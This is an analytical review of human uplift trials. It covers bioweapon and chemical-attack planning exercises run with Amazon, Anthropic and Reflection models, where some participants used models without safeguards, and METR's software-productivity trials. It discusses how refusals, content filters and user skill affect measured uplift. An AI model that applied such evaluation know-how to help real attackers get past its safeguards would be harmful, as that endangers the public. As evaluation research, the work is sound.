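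Krishna and colleagues take the lack of uplift in the other three domains as confirmation that Amazon's safety systems worked there. That follows only if the model could have helped participants without those systems. The result would have looked the same if the model was not good enough to help, or if participants did not know how to get the best from it.

Amazon responded to the radiological finding by training the model further and strengthening its content filters. Gupta and colleagues write that the model was below the thresholds in a retest, but they don't say how many people took part or how skilled they were. These details matter more after such changes, because persistent and experienced users cope better with refusals.

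### What a written profile can supply

Amazon gave each participant a one-page profile, approximately, of the attacker they were to play. The profiles were based on real cases and covered the attacker's life history, path to radicalisation and motives. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the attacker worked alone, had $7,500 and aimed to harm at least 100 people. In the nuclear scenario, the attacker was a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000. Participants wrote their plans in the first person ("I will...").

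The budget and the fixed aim are the most useful parts of the attacker profiles because they let the graders judge every plan against the same resources. Otherwise, one participant might plan for a garden shed and another for a government laboratory, and those differences in ambition would obscure any effect of the model.

However, because the trial chose the weapon and target for participants, it couldn't measure how much a model helps novices make that choice. Real attackers have to choose for themselves, and a model might help a novice most by steering them towards something they could manage.

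It is less clear that a life story makes people plan as an attacker would. Behlendorf and Ackerman, who also co-authored the trial, had tested the method earlier in *DESSRT* (2023). They had 143 university students spend eight hours planning attacks on aviation under one of three randomly assigned profiles. The profile made a statistically significant difference to how students tried to evade security, but not to which weapons they chose. This suggests that the students responded at least in part to what they had read. However, the study compared the profiles only with each other, so it can't show whether students with any of them resembled real attackers.

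Evidence from forecasting research is discouraging. In the study *Role Thinking*, students imagined themselves as the people involved in nine real conflicts and predicted what those people would decide. Novices were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the roles with one another reached 60%. Amazon's participants each wrote their own plan from a written profile, which is closer to imagining a role than to acting it out with others. But their task was to write a workable plan, not to predict a decision, and Amazon had already made the biggest decisions for them.

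People who run red-team exercises generally agree that participants must not assume the adversary thinks as they do. Researchers at the University at Albany found no direct test of this advice in the literature. CAOE's *validating risk models* describes a project to compare several kinds of red teaming with the historical record. This would be a better check than asking participants whether they felt in character.

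Even a convincing role can't give participants an attacker's persistence. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that stand-ins differ systematically from real adversaries in their motives and incentives. Reading that an attacker is obsessed can't make someone work through the night or return to a problem after failing at it for a month. Participants can also stop caring about the plan when the session ends, whatever their pay or bonus.

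Weak motivation affects people with and without the model, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it can change the size of the uplift in either direction. Someone who is mildly interested may get a decent plan from a chatbot with little effort but give up if they have to search the web instead, which would make the model look more useful than it would be to a determined attacker. But a determined attacker might question the model much more persistently, check its answers and learn which questions it handles badly, in which case the trial would understate the uplift. Six hours of role-play can't show which effect is larger.

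Role-play also can't give participants skill with AI tools. If Amazon had written a profile of an attacker who had used language models every day for years, participants could have planned within that character's budget and beliefs, but the quality of their prompts would still have depended on their own skill.

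## Small trials run by developers before release

Trials the size of Amazon's are unusual. Anthropic and the AI company Reflection tested models before release on groups of roughly ten people, who worked for five to 16 hours. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run a trial of this kind, though it did not count the 2024 trials by OpenAI and Meta.

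Release schedules are a large part of the reason, since they leave developers only days or weeks to test a finished model. Luca Righetti mentions in an essay for METR that four new frontier models came out while Active Site ran its trial. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its top models in under six months, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A trial as long as Active Site's, with time for recruitment and grading, would barely fit between two such releases.

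Companies can save time by starting a trial before the model is finished. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because human trials take longer than automated tests. It then used automated tests to check that the early version was about as capable as the released one. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic did not directly compare the early and released versions but expected them to be similar. Testing an early version can understate the risk if the final model is more capable. In 2025, Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably weaker than the final one.

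In its September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

Righetti proposes running large trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are recruited. But the plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which is possible for a model on its own servers but not for one that people have already downloaded.

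### Anthropic's planning trials in 2025

Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control arm had basic internet resources, and the treatment arm also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Some participants were Anthropic employees, and others were contractors from the company Sepal. They could use any software but got no help or instruction with it, so the trial measured what they could do with their existing skills. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

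When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, all the participants were contractors from two companies, Sepal and Mercor. Each group had 8 to 10 people, who were given up to two days. Participants again got no guidance on tools, though those in the treatment groups could use Claude's research feature and its extended reasoning mode. Anthropic compared both models with the same control group.

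| Model | Participants | Internet only | With Claude | Uplift (points) | Uplift (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sepal contractors | 24% | 50% | 26 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 30 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Sepal and Mercor contractors | 25% | 42% | 17 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Sepal and Mercor contractors | 25% | 63% | 38 | 2.53 |

Deloitte changed its marking scheme between the trials of 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Sonnet 4, which looks less helpful in this table. Under the new scheme, the factor for 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53 instead of about 2.1, a larger change than the difference between the two models.

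Anthropic judged that an uplift factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. The Opus 4 trial could not have shown a factor of 5, because the control group averaged 25% and a perfect score would be only four times as high. Only the 2.8 threshold could therefore affect the decision.

The factor measured for Opus 4 was below that limit, but the trial was too small to show that the true factor was also below it. Anthropic reports a spread of ±13 points for both groups. If that is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. The result also depended on who was in the group. Replacing two of nine average Opus 4 users with people who could score 95% with it would have raised the factor to 2.8.

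All the participants' plans contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless considered the 2.53-fold uplift close enough to its limit that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections, and it released Opus 4 with them. That was sensible given how small the trial was.

### Staff compared with contractors

Only the trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a comparison between staff and contractors. Employees of an AI company presumably use its models far more than most people do, so they should gain more from Claude if skill with it makes a big difference.

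Staff gained slightly more from Claude than the contractors did. They scored 7 points higher than the contractors with Claude and 3 points higher without it, a difference in uplift of 4 points. Measured as the ratio of scores with Claude to scores without it, the two groups' uplift was almost identical.

Skill with the model could explain those 4 points, but so could other differences between the groups. According to a chart caption in Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the contractors had two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them built to refuse less. The staff had another preview version or the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the contractors' models were more helpful, the comparison would understate any advantage staff had in skill. Staff may also have differed from contractors in education or in how much they cared about the result.

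Chance could easily account for the difference too. Anthropic doesn't report the group sizes, but if each group had ten people and the reported spreads are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the staff's extra uplift would run from about −16 to +24 points. The trial could therefore have missed an advantage nearly as large as the whole average uplift, so it is no evidence that proficiency is unimportant.

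In both groups, scores varied more than twice as much with Claude as without it (by 20 or 21 points, compared with 9), perhaps because some people got much more out of the model than others. But Anthropic also pooled results from several versions of the model, which would widen the spread even among equally skilled users. With Opus 4, scores varied no more than without it. Better models may take less skill to use, as the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis found with low-quality prompts, but groups of 8 to 10 are too small to establish that from the spread.

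One employee scored 91%. Anthropic had set a group average of 80% in advance as its formal threshold for dangerous capability, so a single score could not cross it. Anthropic also examined the plans and reported that even the best one contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality.

Employees are convenient participants because a company can recruit them quickly and trust them with an unrestricted model. If they know the model well, they may also show more closely what a practised user could do. But they know what the trial is for and have a stake in the product, and few would-be attackers have a similar education. Employees' results are most useful alongside those of outsiders who used the same version of the model, a comparison the 3.7 Sonnet trial lacked.

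### Experts and AI specialists in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was already treating its best models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so another trial with novices would have been less likely to change its safeguards. Anthropic focused instead on whether the models could help scientists with much harder tasks.

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours over three days to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

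| Group | People or runs | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview without a human user | 5 | – | 4.0 |

The biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with Opus 4.5. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at this, and Anthropic cautions that conditions differed between the trials. Everyone had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over an extra day, which may have given them more time to think between sessions. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

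Anthropic ran Mythos Preview by itself with extra tools to test whether participants were failing to get the best performance from it. On average, the model did about as well alone as the biologists did with it, and its five protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of theirs. A typical participant therefore added little to what the model could do on its own. The best participant's protocol had two critical failures, while each of the model's had at least three. This difference is small, and the best of 12 participants' protocols will usually beat the best of five model runs even if the two groups are equally good on average.

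In June 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams and gave each one an "LLM power-user" to supply the AI skill. Each team also had a biologist and someone with operational experience. All five planned a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had at least one critical gap. In a separate chemical trial, seven chemists worked alone with the model and three worked with only the internet.

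Adding a power-user to each team brings a trial closer to measuring how much a model helps the people who are best at using it, without waiting for a biologist to become good at prompting. It also resembles how a real group might divide its work. But every team had both a power-user and the model, so the trial can't separate their contributions. A few teams without a power-user would have shown how much AI skill matters. RAND's black team of experienced model users had the same limitation two years earlier.

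Anthropic also paired six biologists with AI experts for a harmless task, protecting a crop against an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists and three were specialists in plant disease. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist pairs had beaten all three specialist pairs. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had removed the specialists' advantage. However, if all six pairs had been equally good, the generalists would have done at least this well 20% of the time, in 4 of the 20 possible orderings of generalists and specialists.

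When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs for Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others. Every pair in both exercises had access to AI, so neither exercise measured uplift. Graders estimated that the June strategies would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but Anthropic did not have anyone attempt the task without it.

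The 2026 cards contain qualitative evidence that a user's ability matters. In the chemical tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that "the more expertise and model elicitation, the more capability the model provided". It expected better prompting and software to reduce some of the model's faults, such as inventing citations and forgetting instructions during long sessions. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic's own STEM fellows, who joined the September tests as non-expert attackers, found that they needed their scientific knowledge to ask useful questions.

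The time limit changed much less than the participants did, rising from 12 hours in the first of these trials to 16 in most later ones. A PhD biologist can get further in 16 hours than a novice, but a serious group would have months.

### Reflection's trial of Beam

Reflection tested its Beam model with novices in 2026 and published the results in November. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. To learn whether it would add to the risk from models already available, Reflection compared it with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

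An outside company recruited people with no more than an undergraduate education and no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with the models given false names so that participants didn't know which one they had. Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, relying only on the model. Reflection excluded one other participant, who did not finish.

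The *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't mention onboarding or screening for experience with AI, so either group could have included complete beginners or very experienced users. It also doesn't explain how Reflection decided who got which model.

An expert marked each plan against 14 indicators, using a scheme developed with Nemesys Insights, the consultancy behind Amazon's trial.

| Group | People | Scored zero | Median | Mean | Highest score |
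|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.4 | about 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6.6 | 56 |

Reflection concluded that Beam had a slight safety advantage in this setting and that neither model gave novices material help. The trial had no group without a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but could not measure the uplift from either. It still provides some evidence about typical users, because 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, the lowest possible score, so a model can't have raised their scores. The uplift for the other three is unknown.

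Refusals may explain part of the gap between the models. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. That difference would matter less to a capable attacker, who could modify a downloaded model. If a later trial found a problem, Reflection could not tighten the safeguards on copies of Beam already downloaded, so it had more reason than Anthropic to run a long trial before release. Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models when it published the report.

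### How one person decided the result

The person who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Without that person, the group's mean falls from 6.6 to 1.1, and its lead over Beam shrinks from 6.2 points to 0.7.

Suppose this participant was simply very good at getting help from language models and would have scored 56 with either one. Swapping them with a Beam user who scored zero would have raised Beam's mean to 6.0 and lowered Kimi's to 1.0, making Beam look like the more dangerous model.

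The size of the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models. If everyone would have scored the same with either model and Reflection assigned people at random, a gap of at least 6.2 points would appear whenever the two highest scorers ended up in the same group. The chance of that is 9 in 19, or 47%.

Small trials will often give misleading comparisons between models if few participants are skilled at using them. If one novice in 20 can get a dangerous plan out of a model, a group of ten has a 60% chance of including no such person. When two groups of ten test two equally helpful models, there is a 48% chance that exactly one group will include anyone with this skill. One model will then seem much more helpful than the other only because of who was in each group.

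It is therefore not very reassuring that none of the Beam users scored highly. Even if 26% of novices could do well with Beam, a group of ten would include none of them about one time in 20.

Researchers often remove an extreme value, or use the median to limit its influence. This makes sense when the value is probably a mistake or when they want to describe the typical person. Here, either method would hide the result of the one participant who made substantial progress. That result matters to a risk assessor because one capable attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. Reflection reported the score but treated it mainly as a reason to distrust the average. It would have been better to try to explain it.

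The score of 56% may overstate how much Kimi K3 helped. Reflection screened people by education, not by what they knew, so a participant with a humanities degree may have read a lot about viruses and might have scored just as well with a search engine. Kimi K3 might also have given an unusually good answer by chance, or the marker might have been generous. The score also doesn't show that the plan would work, because Reflection deliberately left several key steps out of the marking scheme to keep the scheme itself from being dangerous, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Anthropic's employee scored 91% with a plan that would have failed.

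Prior knowledge or skill seems more likely than pure luck, because a score of 56 requires success on several parts of the plan, and almost everyone else failed on all of them. The transcript could help show whether the participant or the model supplied the important ideas. If the participant did, the score is weak evidence about the model. But if the model supplied them in response to persistent, careful questions, other people could learn to ask the same way. Reflection could also have put the same questions to Beam to see whether it would have helped as much. The report doesn't describe any such follow-up.

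In one of its 2026 trials, Anthropic had ten biologists use Mythos Preview to develop a catastrophic scenario. A single strong user could produce a notable result, because the criteria called for just one credible plan that graders thought the model had substantially improved. Anthropic also required the results to be distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan met the standard.

A rule like this keeps the most capable participant's result from being lost in an average, but its outcome depends heavily on how many people take part. If each person has a 2% chance of producing a plan that wrongly convinces the graders, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% with ten people and 87% with 100. The chance of including an exceptional user also rises with the number of participants, so the best scores from a trial of ten and a trial of 500 are not directly comparable.

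## METR's trials of software developers with coding tools

In July 2025 METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed down experienced software developers. Critics objected that the developers were still learning to use the tools. This is the best-known dispute over whether a trial measured an AI tool or its users' inexperience with it. The participants were all experts at the task, so a lack of subject knowledge can't explain the result, as it might in a trial with novices.

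### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed.

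Every developer worked under both conditions, so a difference in skill between the arms can't explain the result. Inexperience with the tools was a possible effect modifier in this trial rather than a confound, because AI might still have helped developers who knew the tools better.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be somewhat harder, so the researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

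Developers could use any AI tool. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model that can search and edit files and run commands, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before the study, 93% had used tools like ChatGPT, most for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them live training and checked that they could prompt Cursor to edit files in their own project, accept its changes and undo them. METR also gave them feedback during the study.

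Knowing when not to use the tool is harder than these basic operations, and the developers seem to have judged it badly. They were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it and lost little time. But in the screen recordings that METR analysed, they used it on 84% of the tasks that allowed it. METR thinks over-optimism about AI probably contributed to the slowdown. Over-optimism also makes it harder to learn from practice, because people who believe they are working faster have little reason to change how they work.

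### The learning-curve objection

Willison (2025), a software engineer who writes about AI tools, argued that the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve is. More than half the developers were new to Cursor, and having to fit it into their usual way of working would slow them down until they had mastered it. Commentators drew attention to the one developer listed as having more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, who worked faster with AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* put this developer's gain in speed at 38%, while the trial paper's own estimate is that tasks took about 25% less time.

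The argument resembles the toy example in which a useful system slows people down until they learn to use it. If that happened here, developers should have improved with practice. Becker and colleagues looked for this in three ways. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The slowdown was similar when the researchers left out each developer's first few AI tasks, up to the first eight. It also didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of Cursor use, including hours from before the trial.

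These checks make a short learning curve unlikely but provide little evidence about a long one. Developers completed an average of 8.5 AI tasks each, at about two hours per task, so a typical participant gained only about 17 hours of practice during the trial. Leaving out the first eight tasks also excludes anyone who did eight or fewer, so that check depends on the few developers who did many more.

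Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied to Willison in an online discussion that Willison then reproduced. Rush pointed out that some earlier studies had found large gains among developers with no more experience of their tools than METR's had, so inexperience alone can't explain why METR's result was different. This is a good point, but those studies mostly used small artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. It may take little skill to get a model to write a standard program, and much more to get it to make a correct change to a million lines of code that are unfamiliar to the model.

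Rush also noted that over 90% of the developers had reasonable experience of prompting. Before the result came out, that was the only kind of experience most outside reviewers had worried about, and people generally thought Cursor was easy to pick up for anyone who knew VSCode, the editor it is based on. The expert forecasters knew how experienced the developers were and still predicted large gains. So the learning-curve explanation came after the result, but it could still be right, because the experts may have underestimated how much there was to learn.

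Rush also said that people who rely on AI for years may get worse at working without it. In any trial with very experienced users, this would raise the measured gain even if the AI helped no more than before. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours unaided and an hour and a half with AI, a saving of 25%. If the developer's unaided time later rises to two and a half hours and the time with AI stays the same, the saving becomes 40%. Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, and that the trial could not test this.

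Willison agreed with Rush that no single factor was likely to explain the slowdown, but he favoured the explanation that the developers knew their own projects extremely well. A developer who already knows which line to change has little to gain from a model that must first find it. METR found moderate evidence that this familiarity contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed developers more on kinds of task they had done often, and they reported that it helped most with unfamiliar ones.

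### One or two experienced users

The developer with over 50 hours of Cursor use is very weak evidence for the learning-curve theory. The trial's overall margin of error suggests that a 25% time saving measured over one developer's roughly 15 tasks, split between the two conditions, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 60% less time to 40% more. That range includes the 19% slowdown found for the whole group. Even if AI had slowed all 16 developers by exactly 19%, the best result among them would typically show a saving of about 30% by chance alone.

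After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Becker and colleagues explain in a footnote that adding this developer to the over-50-hours group reduces the group's estimated time saving from about 25% to roughly zero.

Correcting a single survey answer therefore removed the trial's only sign that experience helped. The trial doesn't show that experience doesn't help, either, because by the same rough calculation the interval for two developers runs from about 36% less time to 56% more, which leaves a large benefit possible. METR reasonably listed below-average use of AI tools among ten factors whose effect was unclear.

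A trial to answer the question would need many developers with hundreds of hours of practice who are willing to do half their work without AI. METR found such people hard to recruit for its next trial.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It again assigned tasks at random, more than 800 in all. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February but warned that they were unreliable.

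| Group | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from +19% to −18% is probably not just chance. If the two estimates were independent and nothing had really changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. But the returning developers had better tools and several more months to practise, so the improvement doesn't show whether inexperience caused the original slowdown. There were also only ten of them, and they had chosen to come back. Their advantage over the new developers could easily be chance.

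METR distrusts these figures mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers than before declined to join the study for this reason, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more people to decline.

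Some developers submitted tasks but did not finish all the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Unlike a refusal to join, this can bias the comparison between tasks done with and without AI. For example, if developers abandon the slowest unaided tasks, the time without AI looks shorter than it really is, and AI seems to save less time than it does.

METR believes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain, because the missing people and tasks were those with the highest expected gains. This reasoning assumes that developers' expectations were informative, but in the first trial they were wrong even about the direction of the effect. Some evidence suggests they were more informative in the second. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall but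 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the same pattern holds for the tasks developers held back, METR is right about the direction of the bias, but its size is unknown because nobody timed those tasks.

### Why skilled users are harder to randomise

The more AI speeds up someone's work, the more time that person loses by joining a trial with a no-AI control condition. If half of a set of tasks must be done without AI, a developer who works 20% faster with it needs about 10% more time to finish the set than if AI were allowed throughout. A developer who works ten times as fast with AI needs five and a half times as long. The people whose gains researchers most want to measure therefore have the strongest reason to refuse to take part.

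This can hide progress in the models. In the invented example below, each skill group contains a third of the developers, and anyone who would save more than 30% of their time refuses to take part.

| | Time saved, year 1 | Time saved, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Least skilled third | 0% | 10% |
| Middle third | 20% | 40% |
| Most skilled third | 50% | 60% |
| True average | 23% | 37% |
| Average among those who take part | 10% | 10% |

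Better models help every group, and the true average rises by 14 points. But the trial's estimate is the same in both years because the middle group has joined the refusers. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the models had stopped getting more useful.

Higher pay would bring some people back, but the increase might have to be large. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. Nobody lost their tools, and a model had estimated the respondents' salaries from their employer and location. METR also expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

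METR has suggested shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks. However, more of them might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise because developers differ so much in speed.

Giving everyone the same set task is more promising. METR's developers were doing work they cared about, so being without AI delayed their own projects. People who are paid to do an exercise, as in the biology trials, lose only some convenience when they can't use AI. But an expert AI user might still decline to join a trial that could mean eight weeks without a chatbot, or put in little effort if assigned to the control arm. Researchers who recruit such people for a misuse trial, to measure uplift among the best users, should expect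 both problems.

### Comparing two models, and other substitutes

Giving every participant AI is one way to keep skilled users in a trial. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

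Nobody had to give up AI, so a skilled user had much less reason to refuse. But the result is the gain over another model, as in Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3, not the uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as people without AI, but somebody would still have to measure the doubling. Multiplying the two gains also assumes that the ratio stays the same at every level of performance.

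METR (2026) estimated time savings without a control condition. It took 5,305 transcripts from the coding agent Claude Code, produced by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent. The researcher considers this a soft upper limit and thinks the true gain in productivity is much lower, partly because people give an agent tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand, and each of these counts as a large saving.

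METR tried to avoid this problem in its survey by asking about the value of people's work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Respondents who had more experience with AI tools reported larger gains, as did those who used them more. This fits the idea that proficiency matters, but people who gain a lot from AI also tend to use it more, and all of these gains are self-reported estimates. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

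### Whether agents reduce the need for skill

In the 2025 trial, developers prompted a model inside an editor, and many later switched to agents that carry out whole tasks on their own. If an agent needs little guidance, differences in tool proficiency should matter less. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that offers some evidence on this. The experiment grew out of CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results by running the original code. The best agents now score close to 100% on it, so the researchers wanted to know how much such an agent helps a person.

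Five of the paper's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. Half of their 50 attempts used OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4, and the other half used ordinary web search and no generative AI. Random assignment determined who worked on which paper and with which tools, and nobody tried the same paper twice. Each attempt had a three-hour limit.

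Participants took 2.11 times as long without the agent as with it. The real ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 unaided attempts reached the time limit and none of those with the agent did. The measure also includes time when the agent was working and the person could have been doing something else. But five participants are too few to represent researchers in general, and they also wrote the paper, so they may have wanted the agent to do well.

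The agent did all the work after the person had started it in 19 of the 25 attempts that used it, and needed only minor suggestions in three others. It made major errors in one attempt, and in another it spent a long time on the wrong approach before it stopped and asked for help.

These numbers put a rough limit on how much a user's skill could affect success. An unskilled user who left the agent alone and failed in all six of the other attempts would have succeeded 76% of the time. A perfect user would have reached 100%, so skill could have added at most 24 percentage points. Chatbot users in Scale AI's trial lost right answers, and an agent that does the work itself gives people fewer chances to do that.

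However, this limit applies to one kind of task and to a prompt that the researchers had written. Everyone used the same template, which told the agent to stop and ask for help if it failed to solve a problem in two or three tries, so the experiment removed most differences in prompting. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial also found that newer models are less affected by poor prompts. A weaker prompt might therefore have done little harm, but Nadgir and colleagues didn't test one.

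The choice of scaffold can matter much more than the wording of the prompt. On the updated CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 at its medium setting solved 95% of tasks in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and 51% in another called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and 92% in Anthropic's Claude Code. A beginner can avoid most of the loss from a poor choice by using the model developer's own scaffold, so on this benchmark making a roughly right choice takes little skill.

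A user's skill matters most on tasks just beyond what the agent can do unaided, and those tasks change with each new model. The agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested needed almost no help with its hacking challenges, while the one in the trial by Yu and colleagues usually got further into the network when a person directed it.

Developers who use agents can also save time by working on several tasks at once, a skill that older trials didn't measure. Some developers in METR's second trial ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken. Someone who runs three agents for two hours and finishes three tasks has spent an average of 40 minutes on each. A trial that records two hours for every task would make this person look no faster than someone who finished one task in that time, and would miss the gains of its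 most proficient users.

Users still have to check the results. The reproduction experiment measured how quickly people finished, not whether they were right, because its only answer key was the published papers, and two of the social science papers were known not to reproduce perfectly. If an agent produces a plausible but wrong result, an expert may notice while a novice may accept it. A study that scores only speed would count both outcomes as successes.

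## Proposals for studying skilled and motivated adversaries

Many of METR's developers refused to work without AI, and most volunteers care far less about an assigned task than an attacker would. People who have run uplift studies have proposed ways to study more skilled and motivated participants. They base these proposals mostly on experience rather than on experiments comparing trained and untrained participants.

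### Training people or recruiting skilled ones

For an appendix to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies on chemical and biological tasks. Several thought that the treatment arm's results depend heavily on how well its members use AI. Researchers can train participants or recruit people who already know the tools.

General lessons in prompting are easy to give but may not change what people do. Active Site's four-hour course covered tools for reading images, yet 40% of the treatment arm never uploaded an image. A lesson on photographing a failed experiment and asking a chatbot what went wrong would probably help more, but it would also teach some biology. Training both arms, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest, keeps the added biology knowledge from biasing the comparison, but all participants then know more than the novices they represent.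 Training both arms also doubles the number of people to train, and control participants who have just learned what a chatbot can do may be more tempted to use one secretly.

Recruiting people who already use AI tools well avoids the need to train participants but narrows the sample. For practical reasons, organisations may recruit their own staff or people with security clearances. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI company employees may have more technical skill than many attackers, and that cleared people may know far more about the subject. Participants who work together may also help each other in a study meant to measure individual performance.

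Many of the interviewees had seen participants use AI less than expected, and some had seen them rely on it too much and forget the web. These problems need different remedies, because reminders and a pleasant interface increase use but make over-reliance worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking actual use, for example by counting people as compliant if they use the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. The developers in METR's study would have met that threshold as a group, even though AI slowed them down. A training course should therefore include practice in deciding when to stop using the chatbot and search the web.

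The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed listed four ways to deal with differences in AI skill: recruit only proficient people, randomise within levels of experience, train everyone, or adjust for skill in the analysis. Recruiting only proficient people lets a small study estimate uplift for the best users, but not average uplift. Training everyone changes the population under study. Adjusting for skill makes the estimate of average uplift more precise, but it shows what skilled people gain only if the analysis lets the effect of AI vary with skill.

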